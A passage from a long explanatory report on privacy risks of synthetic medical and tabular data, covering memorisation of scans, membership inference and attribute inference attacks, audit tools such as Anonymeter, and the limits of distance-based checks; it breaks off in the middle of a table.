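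Scans are especially hard to make anonymous. The folds of the brain differ from person to person, and Scardace and colleagues cite earlier work that matched brain scans to patients with 100% accuracy. Dar and colleagues cite another team that recognised when two chest X-rays came from the same patient, even if the patient's condition had changed between them. Anyone who holds one scan of a patient, such as another hospital or an insurer, could use it to find a copied scan of that patient in a synthetic collection and learn whatever else the copy shows.

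De-identification may even encourage memorisation. The curators of MIMIC-CXR, a widely used public collection of chest X-rays and radiologists' reports, replaced details that could identify patients with three underscores. In *The Devil is in the Prompts*, Dutt (2025) measured how strongly each word of a report influenced an image generator trained on the collection. In the 1% of reports with the strongest effect, the underscores contributed more than any word. Dutt suggests that the generator treats the marker as a label for particular images.

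Removing the marker from the prompt afterwards made the images only slightly more varied. The average distance between 50 images generated from the same report was 0.38 with the marker and 0.42 without it. Dutt compared generated images with one another, not with the source X-rays, so the experiment shows that the generator repeats itself but only suggests that it is copying a patient's X-ray. He advises curators to vary the marker, which takes little effort.

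### What filtering and de-duplication leave behind

Developers can reduce copying in synthetic data by removing duplicates before training, training less, or deleting any copies from the output before releasing it.

Removing duplicates reduced copying only modestly. Nasr and colleagues deleted 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained again. The number of training pictures they could extract fell by 23%, from 1,280 to 986. They expect a bigger effect on web-scale collections, where duplicates play a larger part. But Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, still found largely intact copies in the output of systems whose makers had removed duplicates.

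Altering the source records during training can work better. Dar and colleagues randomly flipped and slightly rotated scans, and the share of X-rays copied fell from 32.6% to 5.6%, about the rate expected from false alarms alone. The reduction was much smaller for knee scans (48% to 27%) and coronary scans (41% to 36%), where the training sets were small. For tables, Fang and colleagues swap some columns between two source rows with the same outcome. This reduces copying but can produce implausible patients, so an improved version swaps closely related columns together.

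Other methods act while the generator is running. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes a way to steer an image generator away from a memorised picture and towards a safer target, since pushing too hard in one direction can ruin the image. For tables generated by language models, Ward and colleagues tried changing digits at random after generation, which stopped the attack but badly distorted the data. Slightly raising the model's chance of choosing less likely digits during generation worked about as well against the attack and reduced accuracy only a little.

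The most direct way to remove copies is to compare the finished output with the source records and delete the matches, but this misses any copies the detector doesn't recognise. Dar and colleagues' detector caught 83% of the X-ray copies that a person had identified, so it would miss about one in six. Scardace and colleagues have since built a detector that does far better than earlier tools on shifted or noisy images, though they have tested it only on single slices of brain scans.

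Even a filter that removes every copy of a real record can reveal information about patients. In the six-patient clinic's records, every man had been in hospital and no woman had, but only some of the naive Bayes generator's rows fit this pattern. If the clinic deletes every row identical to a real patient's, it removes all the rows that fit the pattern, including every Fabry patient. The remaining rows wrongly show that every woman has been in hospital and no man has, and anyone who knows about the filter can reverse this pattern to recover the truth. A large table with many columns would lose only a few rows, and a careful hospital would delete only matches with unusual patients. Even then, the absence of an unusual patient who would be expected in the table can be informative.

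Filtering the output also leaves the generator unchanged. If customers can query the generator, the hospital has to filter every answer, and someone who obtains the generator's parameters can bypass the filter. A filter also removes only copies. It would have found almost nothing to delete in the synthetic film reviews, although their word pairs still gave some indication of which texts the model had been trained on.

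## Membership inference: detecting whose records were used

Membership inference means working out whether a given person's record was among the source records. A generator can reveal this without reproducing any of those records, as the synthetic film reviews showed. Researchers use membership inference more often than any other test to measure how much a synthetic table leaks.

Researchers treat membership inference as a game between two players. One acts as the hospital. She collects source records, tosses a coin to decide whether to include the record of one chosen person, the target, and then trains a generator and releases a synthetic table. The other, the attacker, gets the table and the target's real record and has to say whether that record was included. A random guess is right half the time. If attackers do clearly better than that over many rounds, the table must contain some trace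 of whether the target's record was included.

In practice, an attack gives each person a score and flags everyone above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members (people whose records were in the source data) that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers often summarize an attack's performance over all thresholds with the AUC, the same 0.5-to-1 measure as in the film review experiment. It is the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member.

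### When membership is the secret

An attacker who already holds a person's record can still learn something new by showing that it was in the source data, if the people in that data have a sensitive trait in common. As with the rare-disease register, anyone who can show that a man's record was in a clinic's register of HIV patients learns his diagnosis, even if they started with only his age, his postcode and some blood results. *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection* (van Breugel, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an insurer that obtains a hospital's synthetic cancer data and checks whether an applicant's record helped to make it.

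Knowing that someone is in a big general hospital's files reveals much less, because most people who live nearby have been patients at some point. Knowing that someone is in a complete census reveals nothing. The same attack, equally successful, can therefore be a serious breach for one table and do little harm for another.

Membership inference was a problem in genetics long before anyone sold synthetic patient records. Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a person's DNA profile could use a study's pooled figures to tell whether that person had taken part. The figures recorded only how common each genetic variant was in the whole group and contained no individual rows, real or synthetic. According to Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data*, the result changed the data-sharing policy of the US National Institutes of Health.

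### Training with and without the target

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, attacked synthetic tables by simulating how they were made. Their attacker does not have the hospital's records but has similar ones and knows what kind of generator the hospital used. The attacker draws many samples from the similar records, adds the target's record to half of them, trains a generator of the same kind on each sample, and produces a synthetic table from each generator. Because the attacker knows which of these tables were made with the target's record, they can train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart from features such as column averages, histograms and correlations. The attacker then applies the classifier to the hospital's table to infer whether the target's record was used.

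This attack works much better on some people than on others, as the six-patient clinic and its naive Bayes generator show. Suppose the clinic releases six synthetic rows. An attacker interested in patient 6 runs the rehearsal and finds that Fabry rows appear only in tables made with his record, so the attacker flags him whenever the clinic's table contains a Fabry row. This rule flags him two times in three if his record was used and never if it was not.

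For patient 1, a young woman with asthma, the rehearsal tables hardly differ. Asthma appears in 50% of the generated rows if her record is included and 40% if it is left out. An attacker who flags her whenever at least three of the six rows show asthma also catches her about two-thirds of the time when her record was included. But the same rule flags her 46% of the time when it was not, so a flag is very weak evidence that her record was used.

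In realistic data, Stadler and colleagues also found that generators protected randomly chosen records fairly well but left some outliers exposed. The researchers could not predict which outliers, because this varied with the generator and the dataset, and nobody can tell beforehand which features of the data a generator will preserve. This makes it hard for a hospital to remove the records of its most exposed patients before training. With older methods of anonymisation, the hospital at least knows which columns it has deleted or blurred. The study also found that synthetic data that did resist the attacks had lost much of its usefulness.

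Testing every patient this way would take a lot of computation, because such attacks need hundreds of training runs and deal with one target at a time (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026, *ReMIA*). In one study, researchers needed 75,000 records to attack datasets of 1,000, and few hospitals have 75 times as many records as they want to synthesise.

Scassola and colleagues propose a test that takes less computation because it needs only two training runs. The hospital splits off two groups of patients, trains one generator on each group, and checks whether a classifier that has learned to distinguish the two synthetic tables can also identify which group a real patient belongs to. The test's results rose and fell with those of the attacks that take more computation. But it scores the generator as a whole, so it is better suited to comparing products than to making a decision about the patient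 with Fabry disease. All three researchers work for Aindo, which sells a generator.

### Looking for crowded regions

A generator that fits its source records too closely will produce too many synthetic records near each of them. Early attacks counted the synthetic records around the target to detect this. Van Breugel and colleagues explain why the count is not enough. A synthetic hospital table contains many men of 70 with high blood pressure because any hospital has many such patients, so their number doesn't show whether one particular man was in the source data.

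Their method, DOMIAS, therefore compares the synthetic table with the population. The attacker needs a reference dataset, meaning real records of similar people, and calculates for a target x

score(x) = p_G(x) / p_R(x),

where p_G is the density of synthetic records around x and p_R is the density of real people there, estimated from the reference data. Suppose 3% of synthetic patients and 2.9% of reference patients resemble the man of 70. His score is about 1. A young woman with heart failure might resemble only 0.2% of the synthetic patients, but if she resembles 0.05% of the reference patients, her score is 4. DOMIAS ranks her far above him although 15 times as many synthetic patients look like him.

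Another advantage of the ratio is that changing the scale of the data does not affect it. Replacing incomes with their logarithms squeezes some parts of the scale and stretches others, but this changes both densities by the same factor at any given point. An attack that uses only the synthetic density could reach opposite conclusions about the same person depending on which scale the hospital used.

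Van Breugel and colleagues tried the attack on synthetic versions of a heart failure dataset with about 40,000 patients and 35 columns. A small cluster of patients who took a particular kind of blood pressure drug were considerably easier to detect than the rest. Most older attacks had suggested the opposite, because they look for places where synthetic records are dense, and an unusual patient seldom has many similar records nearby. A hospital that relied on those attacks would have concluded that its minority patients were at the lowest risk of detection.

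On housing data, the attack did little better than guessing when the generator had many training records, but its success rose when the generator had few records or trained for longer. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that even an average near 0.5 can hide a handful of people whom an attack identifies with high confidence. They also warn against treating a failed attack as proof of privacy.

### Why average accuracy misleads

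In the game, half of the targets are members. Outside the laboratory the attacker usually starts with a long list of people, few of whom are in the data. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 applicants and 100 of them are in an HIV register, so that 1% of the candidates are members. Here is how two invented attacks would do:

| | Cautious attack | Eager attack |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 5% | 60% |
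| False positive rate | 0.1% | 40% |
| Accuracy if half the candidates are members | 52% | 60% |
| Members flagged, out of 100 | 5 | 60 |
| Non-members flagged, out of 9,900 | about 10 | 3,960 |
| Share of flags that are right | 34% | 1.5% |

The eager attack has higher average accuracy, but it gives the insurer a list of 4,020 people, nearly all uninfected. An applicant on that list is hardly more likely to have HIV than one chosen at random. The cautious attack misses 95 of the 100 patients, and its average accuracy in the laboratory is little better than a coin toss, but about five of the 15 people on its list have HIV.

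Before the attack, the odds that an applicant is in the register are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 50 for the cautious attack and 1.5 for the eager one. An insurer that starts with better information can be more certain after a flag. If it already knows that the applicant visited the clinic's building every month, and puts the chance of membership at 20%, a flag from the cautious attack raises that chance to 93%.

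*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed judging attacks on machine learning models in general by how often the records they flag really are members when members are scarce. It also introduced an attack that was often right in settings where other attacks seemed to fail. Researchers now commonly report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%.

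Even at 34%, a flag can cause harm, because an insurer does not need proof to refuse somebody. It may find it cheaper to turn away 15 applicants than to insure the five who have an expensive illness, which also harms the ten who were never in the register. It is less clear whether the law would treat the flag as identifying anyone, since the EDPB asks for a result reliable enough to act on but sets no numerical threshold.

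Averages over a whole table similarly hide the exposure of small groups. Tapre (2026), in *Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables*, considers an attack with a 1% false positive rate that detects every member of a group making up 3% of the source data and does no better than chance on everyone else. Its overall true positive rate is just under 4%, which looks weak even though 3% of the people are completely exposed. In one test, Tapre deliberately exposed 741 people in a bank's marketing data. The attack found all 741, yet the table as a whole passed a check that tolerated a 5% leak. It should have failed under the EDPB's rule that everyone must be protected.

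Tapre is developing a product that checks synthetic tables, so he has an interest in showing that ordinary checks fall short. But he also reports that CTGAN and two other ordinary generators, trained on the same bank data, showed no leak above his limits, either overall or in the small group.

### Competitions and benchmarks

The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, organised a public contest for these attacks called MIDST, which closed in February 2025. Shafieinejad, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025*, describe the set-up. The organisers trained diffusion models on samples of 20,000 transactions from a public dataset about a Czech bank. They then gave the participants lists of transactions, exactly half of which came from the training sample. Teams could practise on 30 models of each type for which they had the answers. The organisers ranked the entries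 by true positive rate at a 10% false positive rate, so a team that guessed would score 10%. They received more than 700 submissions from 71 participants, and one team won all four tracks with these scores:

| What the attacker had | Single table | Several linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data and the generator itself | 46% | 35% |
| Synthetic data only | 25% | 23% |

Access to the generator helped attackers a great deal, which supports the advice to release a table and keep the generator private, but attacks still worked without it. *MIA-EPT* (German, Samira and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that came second in one of the tracks without such access. The team trained models on the synthetic table to predict each column from the others, then used these models on the target's real record. If the generator had trained on that record, the predictions tended to be slightly closer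 to the real values.

Attack scores were lower on linked tables, even though these contain more information about each transaction and so should be easier to attack. In the track where attackers were given the generator, only the winner clearly beat guessing. The likely explanation, given in *Finding Connections* (2026), is that existing attacks do not yet use the links between tables. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence that linked tables are safer.

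The contest results do not translate easily into risk for the bank's customers. If 1% of the candidates were members, about 2.5% of those flagged by the best attack without the generator would be members, and about 4.4% of those flagged by the best attack overall. But the teams were competing at a 10% false positive rate, and might have made different choices if the organisers had asked for a few near-certain hits. The contest also tested membership for individual transactions, and an attacker who combined the evidence from all of a customer's transactions might do better.

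A contest on one dataset can't show how much leakage to expect elsewhere. In *Synth-MIA*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks on nine kinds of generator and 48 public datasets, and recorded the result of the most successful attack on each synthetic table. The attackers knew nothing about the generator. Average AUCs ran from 0.54 to 0.59, only modestly better than guessing. Small training sets tended to leak more than large ones. The generators that made the most realistic data, RealTabFormer and TabSyn, also leaked the most, as in the clinic example, where the more faithful generator exposed patient 6.

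The benchmark also found that attacks could flag between 2.6% and 5.3% of members, depending on the generator, with no false positives. Those members would be exposed regardless of what share of the candidates were members. These percentages are probably too high, because the test sets were often small. With a dataset of 1,000 rows, the procedure leaves 100 non-members. An attack that ranked everyone at random would place about 1% of members above all 100 by luck, and the best of 13 unrelated random attacks would place about 3% there. This luck affects all nine generators alike, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the percentages.

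The same doubt applies to Synth-MIA's most surprising result. PATE-GAN, a generator with differential privacy, leaked little on average at a strict privacy setting. But on the ten datasets where attacks did best, they identified 19% of members without a false positive. A guarantee that strict should leave almost nobody detectable without false positives. Either the small test sets made the attacks look more successful than they were, or the software did not provide the protection it was supposed to, a failure Stadler and colleagues had already found in other software of this type.

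*Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight attacks on 2,565 synthetic tables made from 57 datasets to see which an intruder should choose. The most successful attack came first on only 16.2% of the tables. On tables from TabSyn, many pairs of attacks disagreed about 20 to 40% of the records. Combining several attacks, for example by majority vote, gave steadier results than any single attack, though a combination was seldom the best.

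This makes an attacker's job harder, because the attacker has to choose an attack without knowing which records were used. It is a bigger problem for a hospital checking its table, because a single attack will usually understate the leak and may miss patients whom another attack would flag.

The choice of generator may matter more than the choice of attack. *SoK* (2026), a study by the winners of a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested two simple attacks on tables from different generators. The AUCs ranged from 0.50 (no better than guessing) to 1.00 (perfect detection), depending on the generator. The study also found that diffusion models concentrate the risk on people with rare records.

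Some of the highest recent detection rates come from gene data. Tucker and colleagues attacked synthetic profiles based on 4,323 patients with ten types of cancer, each profile covering the activity of 978 genes. At a 1% false positive rate, their baseline attack detected 38% of the members. Even if only 1% of candidates were members, about 28% of the people it flagged would be members. The researchers then removed the broad patterns shared by patients with the same cancer, which any good generator reproduces, and compared only what was left. This version detected 60%, but in a single run with a simpler test procedure. The improvement disappeared on a set of 1,089 breast cancer patients, for which the researchers had no separate reference data.

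### How much would a real attacker know?

Many of these attackers have the target's complete record in the same format as the hospital's table, thousands of similar real records, and sometimes the generator's exact type and settings. *TAMIS* (2025) describes one attack, MAMA-MIA, that requires knowledge of the generator's method and every setting. Somebody who found a synthetic table on a website would have little of this information. On this view, the experiments measure what is possible in a laboratory, and a hospital that blocked release because of them would be protecting against attackers who do not exist.

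Similar records are the easiest kind of knowledge for an attacker to get, because researchers, insurers and other hospitals already have them, and a hospital can't prevent that. Van Breugel and colleagues found that a reference dataset helped even when it came from a moderately different population, and that rough assumptions based on summary statistics were better than nothing.

It is harder to judge whether an attacker would know about the generator. The Synth-MIA team considers this unrealistic, because a hospital can keep the details to itself. Secrecy takes little effort and is worth having, but it is a fragile defence, because researchers who publish a study of synthetic data normally say how they made it, and an attacker can try the few popular programs in turn. German and colleagues call their method model-agnostic, but their attacker knows which type of generator the hospital used.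 The 38% result on gene data also comes from a procedure that trained copies of the same type of generator. Attacks without any such knowledge still work, but usually less well.

The objection is strongest for the target's record. Somebody who has the gene profile of a patient's tumour presumably knows that the patient had cancer, so membership would add little. An insurer with an applicant's medical file would often find the diagnosis in it. The attack is a threat mainly when membership reveals something missing from the attacker's file, as when a general practice has a man's blood results but does not know that he goes to an HIV clinic in another city. The attack can also use only the columns that the attacker's file shares with the synthetic data, and most experiments assume that they share all of them.

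*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) supports the sceptics. It retested one of the strongest attacks on machine learning models, assuming that at most 10% of the candidates were members and making the attacker set the threshold for calling a record a member without knowing which ones were. The records the attack identified as members were then often too unreliable to support a confident claim about any one person, though the study adds that they can still show an attacker whom to investigate further. The study tested classifiers, not generators, but someone attacking a synthetic table also has to set the threshold without knowing who the members are.

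Researchers still have good reason to test with a well-informed attacker. Like the EDPB's test for inferences, the game compares tables made with and without one person's record. A successful attack shows that the table contains information that depends on that record, and a less informed intruder may find another way to use it. These tests are therefore a reasonable way to detect leaks, but a poor guide to how often somebody will exploit them.

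Some recent audits report results for several kinds of attacker. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) tests an attacker who has only the released text, one who also has real texts for comparison, and one who can also use the generator. The auditor chooses which group of people to attack, so a hospital could measure the risk to its rare-disease patients separately.

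Small groups are hard to test, however. Tapre calculated how many people a group needs if the attack has a 1% false positive rate and the hospital will tolerate a 5% leak. With fewer than 49 members, a leak right at the limit can easily produce no hits. With fewer than 152, a safe table will often fail because the hospital can't rule out a leak. A register of 60 patients falls between these two thresholds. The hospital could instead retrain its generator many times with and without each patient, as Stadler and colleagues did for their targets. This is practical for 60 people if the generator is simple, but it would test the hospital's method rather than the particular table it plans to release.

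## Attribute inference and linkage: learning new facts about a person

Suppose a hospital publishes a synthetic table in which 40% of smokers over 60 in a certain town have chronic bronchitis, compared with 10% of non-smokers of the same age. A reader whose neighbour is 67 and smokes concludes that he may well have it. The neighbour's record has leaked only if the guess is better because his record was in the original data. If the generator learned from 2,000 such smokers, leaving him out would hardly change the 40%, and the reader has learned only about smokers in general, which is the purpose of medical research. This distinction is behind the EDPB's No Inference criterion, and anyone who wants to measure leaks has to quantify it.

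In attribute inference, an attacker who knows some facts about a person uses the synthetic data to work out another. In linkage, the attacker matches records about the same person across two datasets. For example, a shop's customer file might give a customer's sex and postcode, while a health survey without names gives the same person's age and number of heart attacks. A synthetic table with all four columns could help the attacker match the two records.

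Unlike membership inference, attribute inference starts from an incomplete record, and it can do harm even if everybody already knows that the person was a patient. Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* that linkage is a more serious breach than membership inference. Linkage shows both that a person is in the dataset and which record is theirs, while membership inference shows only the first. A hospital that tests for only one of these leaks can miss others. *SoK*, the study by the winners of the NIST contest, found that attribute and membership attacks gave conflicting signals for about a third of records.

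### Good guesses that reveal nothing private

Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, imagine an attack on a table of professions that predicts the sex of construction workers with 98% accuracy. It always answers "male", and 98% of construction workers are men. The attack looks like a serious breach when compared with a coin toss, but it is no more accurate than the guess anyone could make about a construction worker who isn't in the table.

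Researchers have greatly overstated what an attack on real data revealed by not comparing it with simple guessing. In 2019 John Abowd, then chief scientist of the US Census Bureau, reported that an attack on the published tables of the 2010 census could correctly reconstruct the records of 46% of the population and identify 17%. As Francis and Wagner recount, Ruggles and Van Riper showed in 2021 that assigning characteristics at random from national statistics reconstructed people about as well. In 2022 Francis showed that one could predict race and ethnicity better than the attack did by assuming that everybody on a block belonged to its largest group. Abowd and colleagues revised their analysis in 2023 to exclude everyone who belonged to that group. They could still predict the race and ethnicity of 0.3% of the population, more than 900,000 people, with 95% precision.

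### Measuring the difference with Anonymeter

Giomi and colleagues built the comparison into an open-source tool called Anonymeter. The hospital sets aside some real records, trains its generator on the rest, and runs the same attack on both groups of people. The generator never received the held-out records, so any success against those people must come from general patterns. The tool treats extra success against people in the source data as a leak, and divides it by the largest excess that a perfect attack could have achieved:

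risk = (source rate − control rate) / (1 − control rate)

If the attacker guesses right for 90% of people in the source data and 88% of held-out people, the excess is 2 points out of a possible 12, so the risk is about 0.17. If the rates were 52% and 50%, the excess would be 2 points out of a possible 50, and the risk would be only 0.04.

A small gap like this is hard to measure. With 2,000 people in each group, sampling error alone means the true risk could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.31. Tapre calculated that if a hospital tolerated a risk of 5%, a safe table would need about 5,300 people in each group to pass reliably when the control rate was 38%, and about 9,800 when it was 53%. By the same formula, a control rate of 88% would require about 63,500 in each group, which is more than a hospital with 50,000 patient files could supply.

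Anonymeter runs three kinds of attack. To single somebody out, the attacker looks for a combination of values that occurs once in the synthetic table, such as a man of 65 in a particular ZIP code who has had four heart attacks, and guesses that exactly one real person fits it. For linkage, the attacker has two partial files, finds the synthetic row nearest to each entry, and joins two entries if they have the same nearest row. For attribute inference, the attacker finds the synthetic row nearest to the known facts about a person and copies the missing value from it. The tool discards any attack that does no better than random guessing.

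Giomi and colleagues first tried the tool on tables into which they had deliberately mixed real source records. The measured risk was about zero when they added none, and generally rose in proportion to the share they added. They then trained CTGAN on three public datasets and measured these average risks:

| Source data | Singling out | Linkage | Attribute inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, a US census income dataset | 5.5% | 0.12% | 1.6% |
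| Texas hospital discharges | 0.3% | 0.09% | 1.0% |
| 1940 US census | 0.4% | 0.29% | 2.9% |

These risks are low, and linkage is the lowest in every row, which fits the common intuition that a generator breaks the one-to-one connection between real and synthetic records. However, the linkage test is not very sensitive on Adult, which has few columns and many people with the same values. Its score stayed at 20% or less even when a large share of the released rows were real source records, so a score of 0.12% is weak evidence of safety. The figures also average over many versions of each attack, including some in which the attacker knew very little, and the targets were random people rather than outliers. Several of the researchers worked for Statice, a Berlin company that sold synthetic data software.

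Francis and Wagner object that a measure of average success overlooks attacks that work on only a few people. In their version, the attacker gives each guess a confidence score and may decline to answer. They compare the attack with the best prediction any method can make from the real data without the target's record. In more than a quarter of their test attacks on moderately anonymised tables, this measure showed a risk where the older approach showed none.

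People in the control group can also resemble the source data too closely. If a husband's bank record is in the source data and his wife's is in the control group, their joint account may make her as easy to attack as him. The tool then counts a leak of his record as a general pattern. Francis and Wagner advise removing such related records or using a baseline method that is less sensitive to them.

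*How Should We Measure Empirical Risk when Synthesizing Population Data?* (Snoke, 2026) discusses tables that cover a whole population, such as a census. Membership in such a table is not secret, but singling someone out becomes easier because a person who is unique in the table is also unique in the population. Holding out a sample would defeat the purpose of a dataset meant to include everyone. A national register of a rare disease has the same problem.

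### Linear reconstruction

Anonymeter's attribute attack uses a synthetic row that resembles the target. *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher, 2023) showed that an attacker can infer an attribute without such a row by combining many statistics that are roughly correct in the synthetic table.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo are in the source data and an attacker wants to know which of them smoke. From the synthetic table, the attacker estimates that there are about 0.9 smokers among Ann and Ben, 1.2 among Ben and Cleo, and 1.8 among Ann and Cleo. No single estimate is enough to classify all three people. But each person either smokes or doesn't, and the only answer close to all three estimates is that Ann and Cleo smoke and Ben does not.

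The real attack defines its groups by facts the attacker already knows, such as being married and employed. To estimate how many people in a group have the secret trait, the attacker takes the share of that group with the trait in the synthetic table and multiplies it by the group's size in the source data. Thousands of overlapping groups give thousands of approximate equations. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, finds the values between 0 and 1 that fit these equations with the least total error, and the attacker rounds each value to yes or no. On a 32-core server, this took under five minutes in almost every setting.

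Annamalai and colleagues replaced the target's secret value with the result of a coin toss before training the generator, so an attacker could not use general patterns to guess it from the target's other details. Without the synthetic table, the attacker would be right half the time. This is a cleaner test than a control group, but it requires training a new generator for each round.

They drew samples of 1,000 records from two datasets. One was a survey of Californians, in which the secret was the person's sex, and the other was a log of calls to the San Francisco fire department, in which it was a yes-or-no fact about the unit that responded. They ran the game 500 times for each setting. Against RAP, a generator that adjusts its records until they reproduce chosen statistics of the source data, the attack was right this often:

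| Synthetic rows released | Californian survey | Fire department calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 87.4% | 94.8% |

The targets were chosen at random from people whose combination of known details was unique in the sample. The result was more worrying than that of Stadler and colleagues, who had found that generators protected random records fairly well. Table size also matters in practice, because a hospital that tests a table of 1,000 rows and then lets customers draw as many as they like offers a much less safe product than the one it tested.

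CTGAN resisted the attack, whose accuracy stayed close to 50% at every size. But CTGAN reproduced the source data's statistics poorly, with an average relative error of at least 20%. Without differential privacy, no generator in the study kept both the best attack's accuracy below 60% and its own errors below 20%.

The main objection to this attack is that it assumes the attacker knows every column except the secret one for everyone in the source data. Annamalai and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption, but point out that institutions often publish several versions of a dataset. The Census Bureau's income survey, for example, is available both as ordinary survey records and as a synthetic version combined with tax data. A hospital that has never released its patient files is less exposed to this attack.

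### What later tests found

*SoK* tested 14 attacks on 13 methods of making tables safe to release. It also retested linear reconstruction on yes-or-no secrets, where the attack did no better than standard prediction methods trained on the synthetic table. The researchers also attacked people whose records had been held out. The table below shows some of the linear reconstruction results, averaged over the generators. The scores give extra weight to rare answers, and guessing would score 50.

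| Secret | Records used for training | People in the source data | Held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (Adult) | 10,000 | 76.1 | 73.8 |
| Income bracket (Adult) | 10,000 | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| Diabetes (US health data) | 1,000 | 59.4 | 53.3 |
| Stroke (US health data) | 1,000 | 58.8 | 51.5 |

The study concludes that most successful inference reflects patterns in the population. The Adult results clearly fit this conclusion, since the attack did almost as well on people outside the source data. The stroke results are an exception. The attack beat guessing by 8.8 points for people in the source data and by only 1.5 for everyone else, so most of what it revealed about people in the data came from their own records. The small sample probably explains much of this gap.

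The score alone therefore doesn't show whether there is a leak, since even a low score can reflect one. In one test, an attacker scored 90 at recovering people's years of schooling, but only because the attacker already knew their level of education. The study also found that two tables can be equally useful for guessing about people outside the source data, while one contains eight times as much memorised information about people in it.

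Some recent studies use a weaker comparison. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that attackers predicted income in the Adult dataset with an accuracy of 0.73 to 0.75, whether they learned from the real table or from synthetic ones made by CTGAN and TVAE, another neural generator. It concludes that synthetic data makes inference no easier than real data does. That is not enough for a hospital, which is trying to avoid releasing the real table. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) uses a separate set of real records to check that its attack does more than fill in a missing value from general patterns.

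### How large is the risk in practice?

Health data researchers have reported much smaller risks than the reconstruction results suggest. In *Evaluating Identity Disclosure Risk in Fully Synthetic Health Data*, El Emam, Mosquera and Bass (2020) used decision trees to make synthetic versions of Washington State hospital discharge records and Canadian COVID-19 case records. They estimated the chance that someone could match a synthetic row to a real person and learn something new about them. A match counted only if enough of the person's sensitive values were unusual and the synthetic row came close to them. The estimated risks were 0.0198 for the hospital records and 0.0086 for the COVID-19 cases. Both were below the commonly used limit of 0.09, and they were four and five times lower, respectively, than the risks for the original data.

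At least one author is affiliated with Replica Analytics, a synthetic data company, and one step in the calculation looks lenient. El Emam and colleagues reduced their risk estimates to allow for errors in the data and for matches that an attacker could not confirm, because attackers in earlier studies had verified only 23% of suspected matches. But this adjustment can at most halve the estimates, so both would pass without it. The method also has no control group, so it counts some chance matches as risk.

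The bigger difference from Annamalai and colleagues is the attacker. El Emam and colleagues assume an attacker with one synthetic table who must find a row that matches a real person. The linear reconstruction attacker needs no matching row, knows nearly everything about everyone in the source data, and may have a million synthetic rows. El Emam and colleagues' low estimates are a reasonable guide for a hospital that releases one table of ordinary size and whose patients' other details are hard to obtain, but they don't show that the same generator would be safe if anyone could query it. They are also averages, which can hide a few badly exposed patients.

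Defenders of synthetic data can also argue that what a hospital would otherwise release may reveal more. *SoK* ran a standard prediction attack on the Adult dataset, using a scale on which always guessing the most common value scored about 10. The attack scored 21 against CTGAN, 39 against the diffusion model TabDDPM, and 52 against cell suppression, an older method that removes records with rare combinations of values and publishes the rest unchanged. Choosing either generator over cell suppression would have reduced the risk in this test, but CTGAN would have reduced it much more.

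In *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (2025), Pilgram, Dankar and 13 colleagues, including El Emam and Francis, polled a panel of experts in three rounds to seek agreement on how to measure these risks. The panel agreed that a correct inference is not a privacy violation in itself, and that a test should compare how accurate guesses are for people in the source data and for people outside it. Even a large gap matters only if the guesses about people in the source data are accurate enough to be useful. The panel advised against testing only the records that look most vulnerable, because a patient with a rare combination of age and postcode may have a very common diagnosis.

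The experts did not settle how much leakage is acceptable. Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues dropped their proposed limits for attribute inference because the evidence for them did not come from privacy research. *Should we synthesize more than we need*, a 2025 study of synthetic medical data, measured only membership inference, on the grounds that no software could yet measure attribute inference meaningfully. That claim seems too strong, since Anonymeter and Francis and Wagner's software both subtract a baseline. However, neither can supply an accepted limit.

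Francis and Wagner suggest their own limit: on a scale where 1 is a perfect attack, they regard data scoring below 0.5 as safe to release without further examination. They would accept an attack that gives an answer for only one person in 1,000 and is right 92% of the time, where general patterns would be right only 10% of the time. They reason that hardly anyone would bother with an attack that yields a usable answer so rarely. That is persuasive if the attacker wants to know about one particular neighbour, but an insurer with a list of all 50,000 patients would get about 50 confident answers, 46 of them right. A single exposed patient can be enough to fail the EDPB's test.

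## Distance checks: why "not too similar" does not show privacy

Few vendors use inference attacks to show that their synthetic data is private. More often, they give customers a report showing that the synthetic records are no closer to the source records than other real people's records are. Many research papers offer the same evidence, which is the main practical support for the premise that synthetic records are anonymous.

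Distance checks began as a safeguard against copying. In *Fidelity and Privacy of Synthetic Medical Data*, Mendelevitch and Lesh (2021) measured the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest real one, as a way for users to check whether a realistic synthetic table is simply the original with slight changes. Their company, Syntegra, sold synthetic medical data.

### The three metrics and the test

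The vendor's software splits the real records into two equal groups. The generator gets one group, the source records, and the other is held out. For each synthetic record, the software finds the nearest source record and measures the distance between them. For columns of categories, such as diagnosis, the distance is usually the number of columns that differ. Numeric columns add the ordinary straight-line distance. The software then measures the distance from each held-out record to its nearest source record. Because the held-out records had no influence on the generator, these distances show how close two people's records come by chance.

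| Metric | What it measures | The synthetic table passes if |
|---|---|---|
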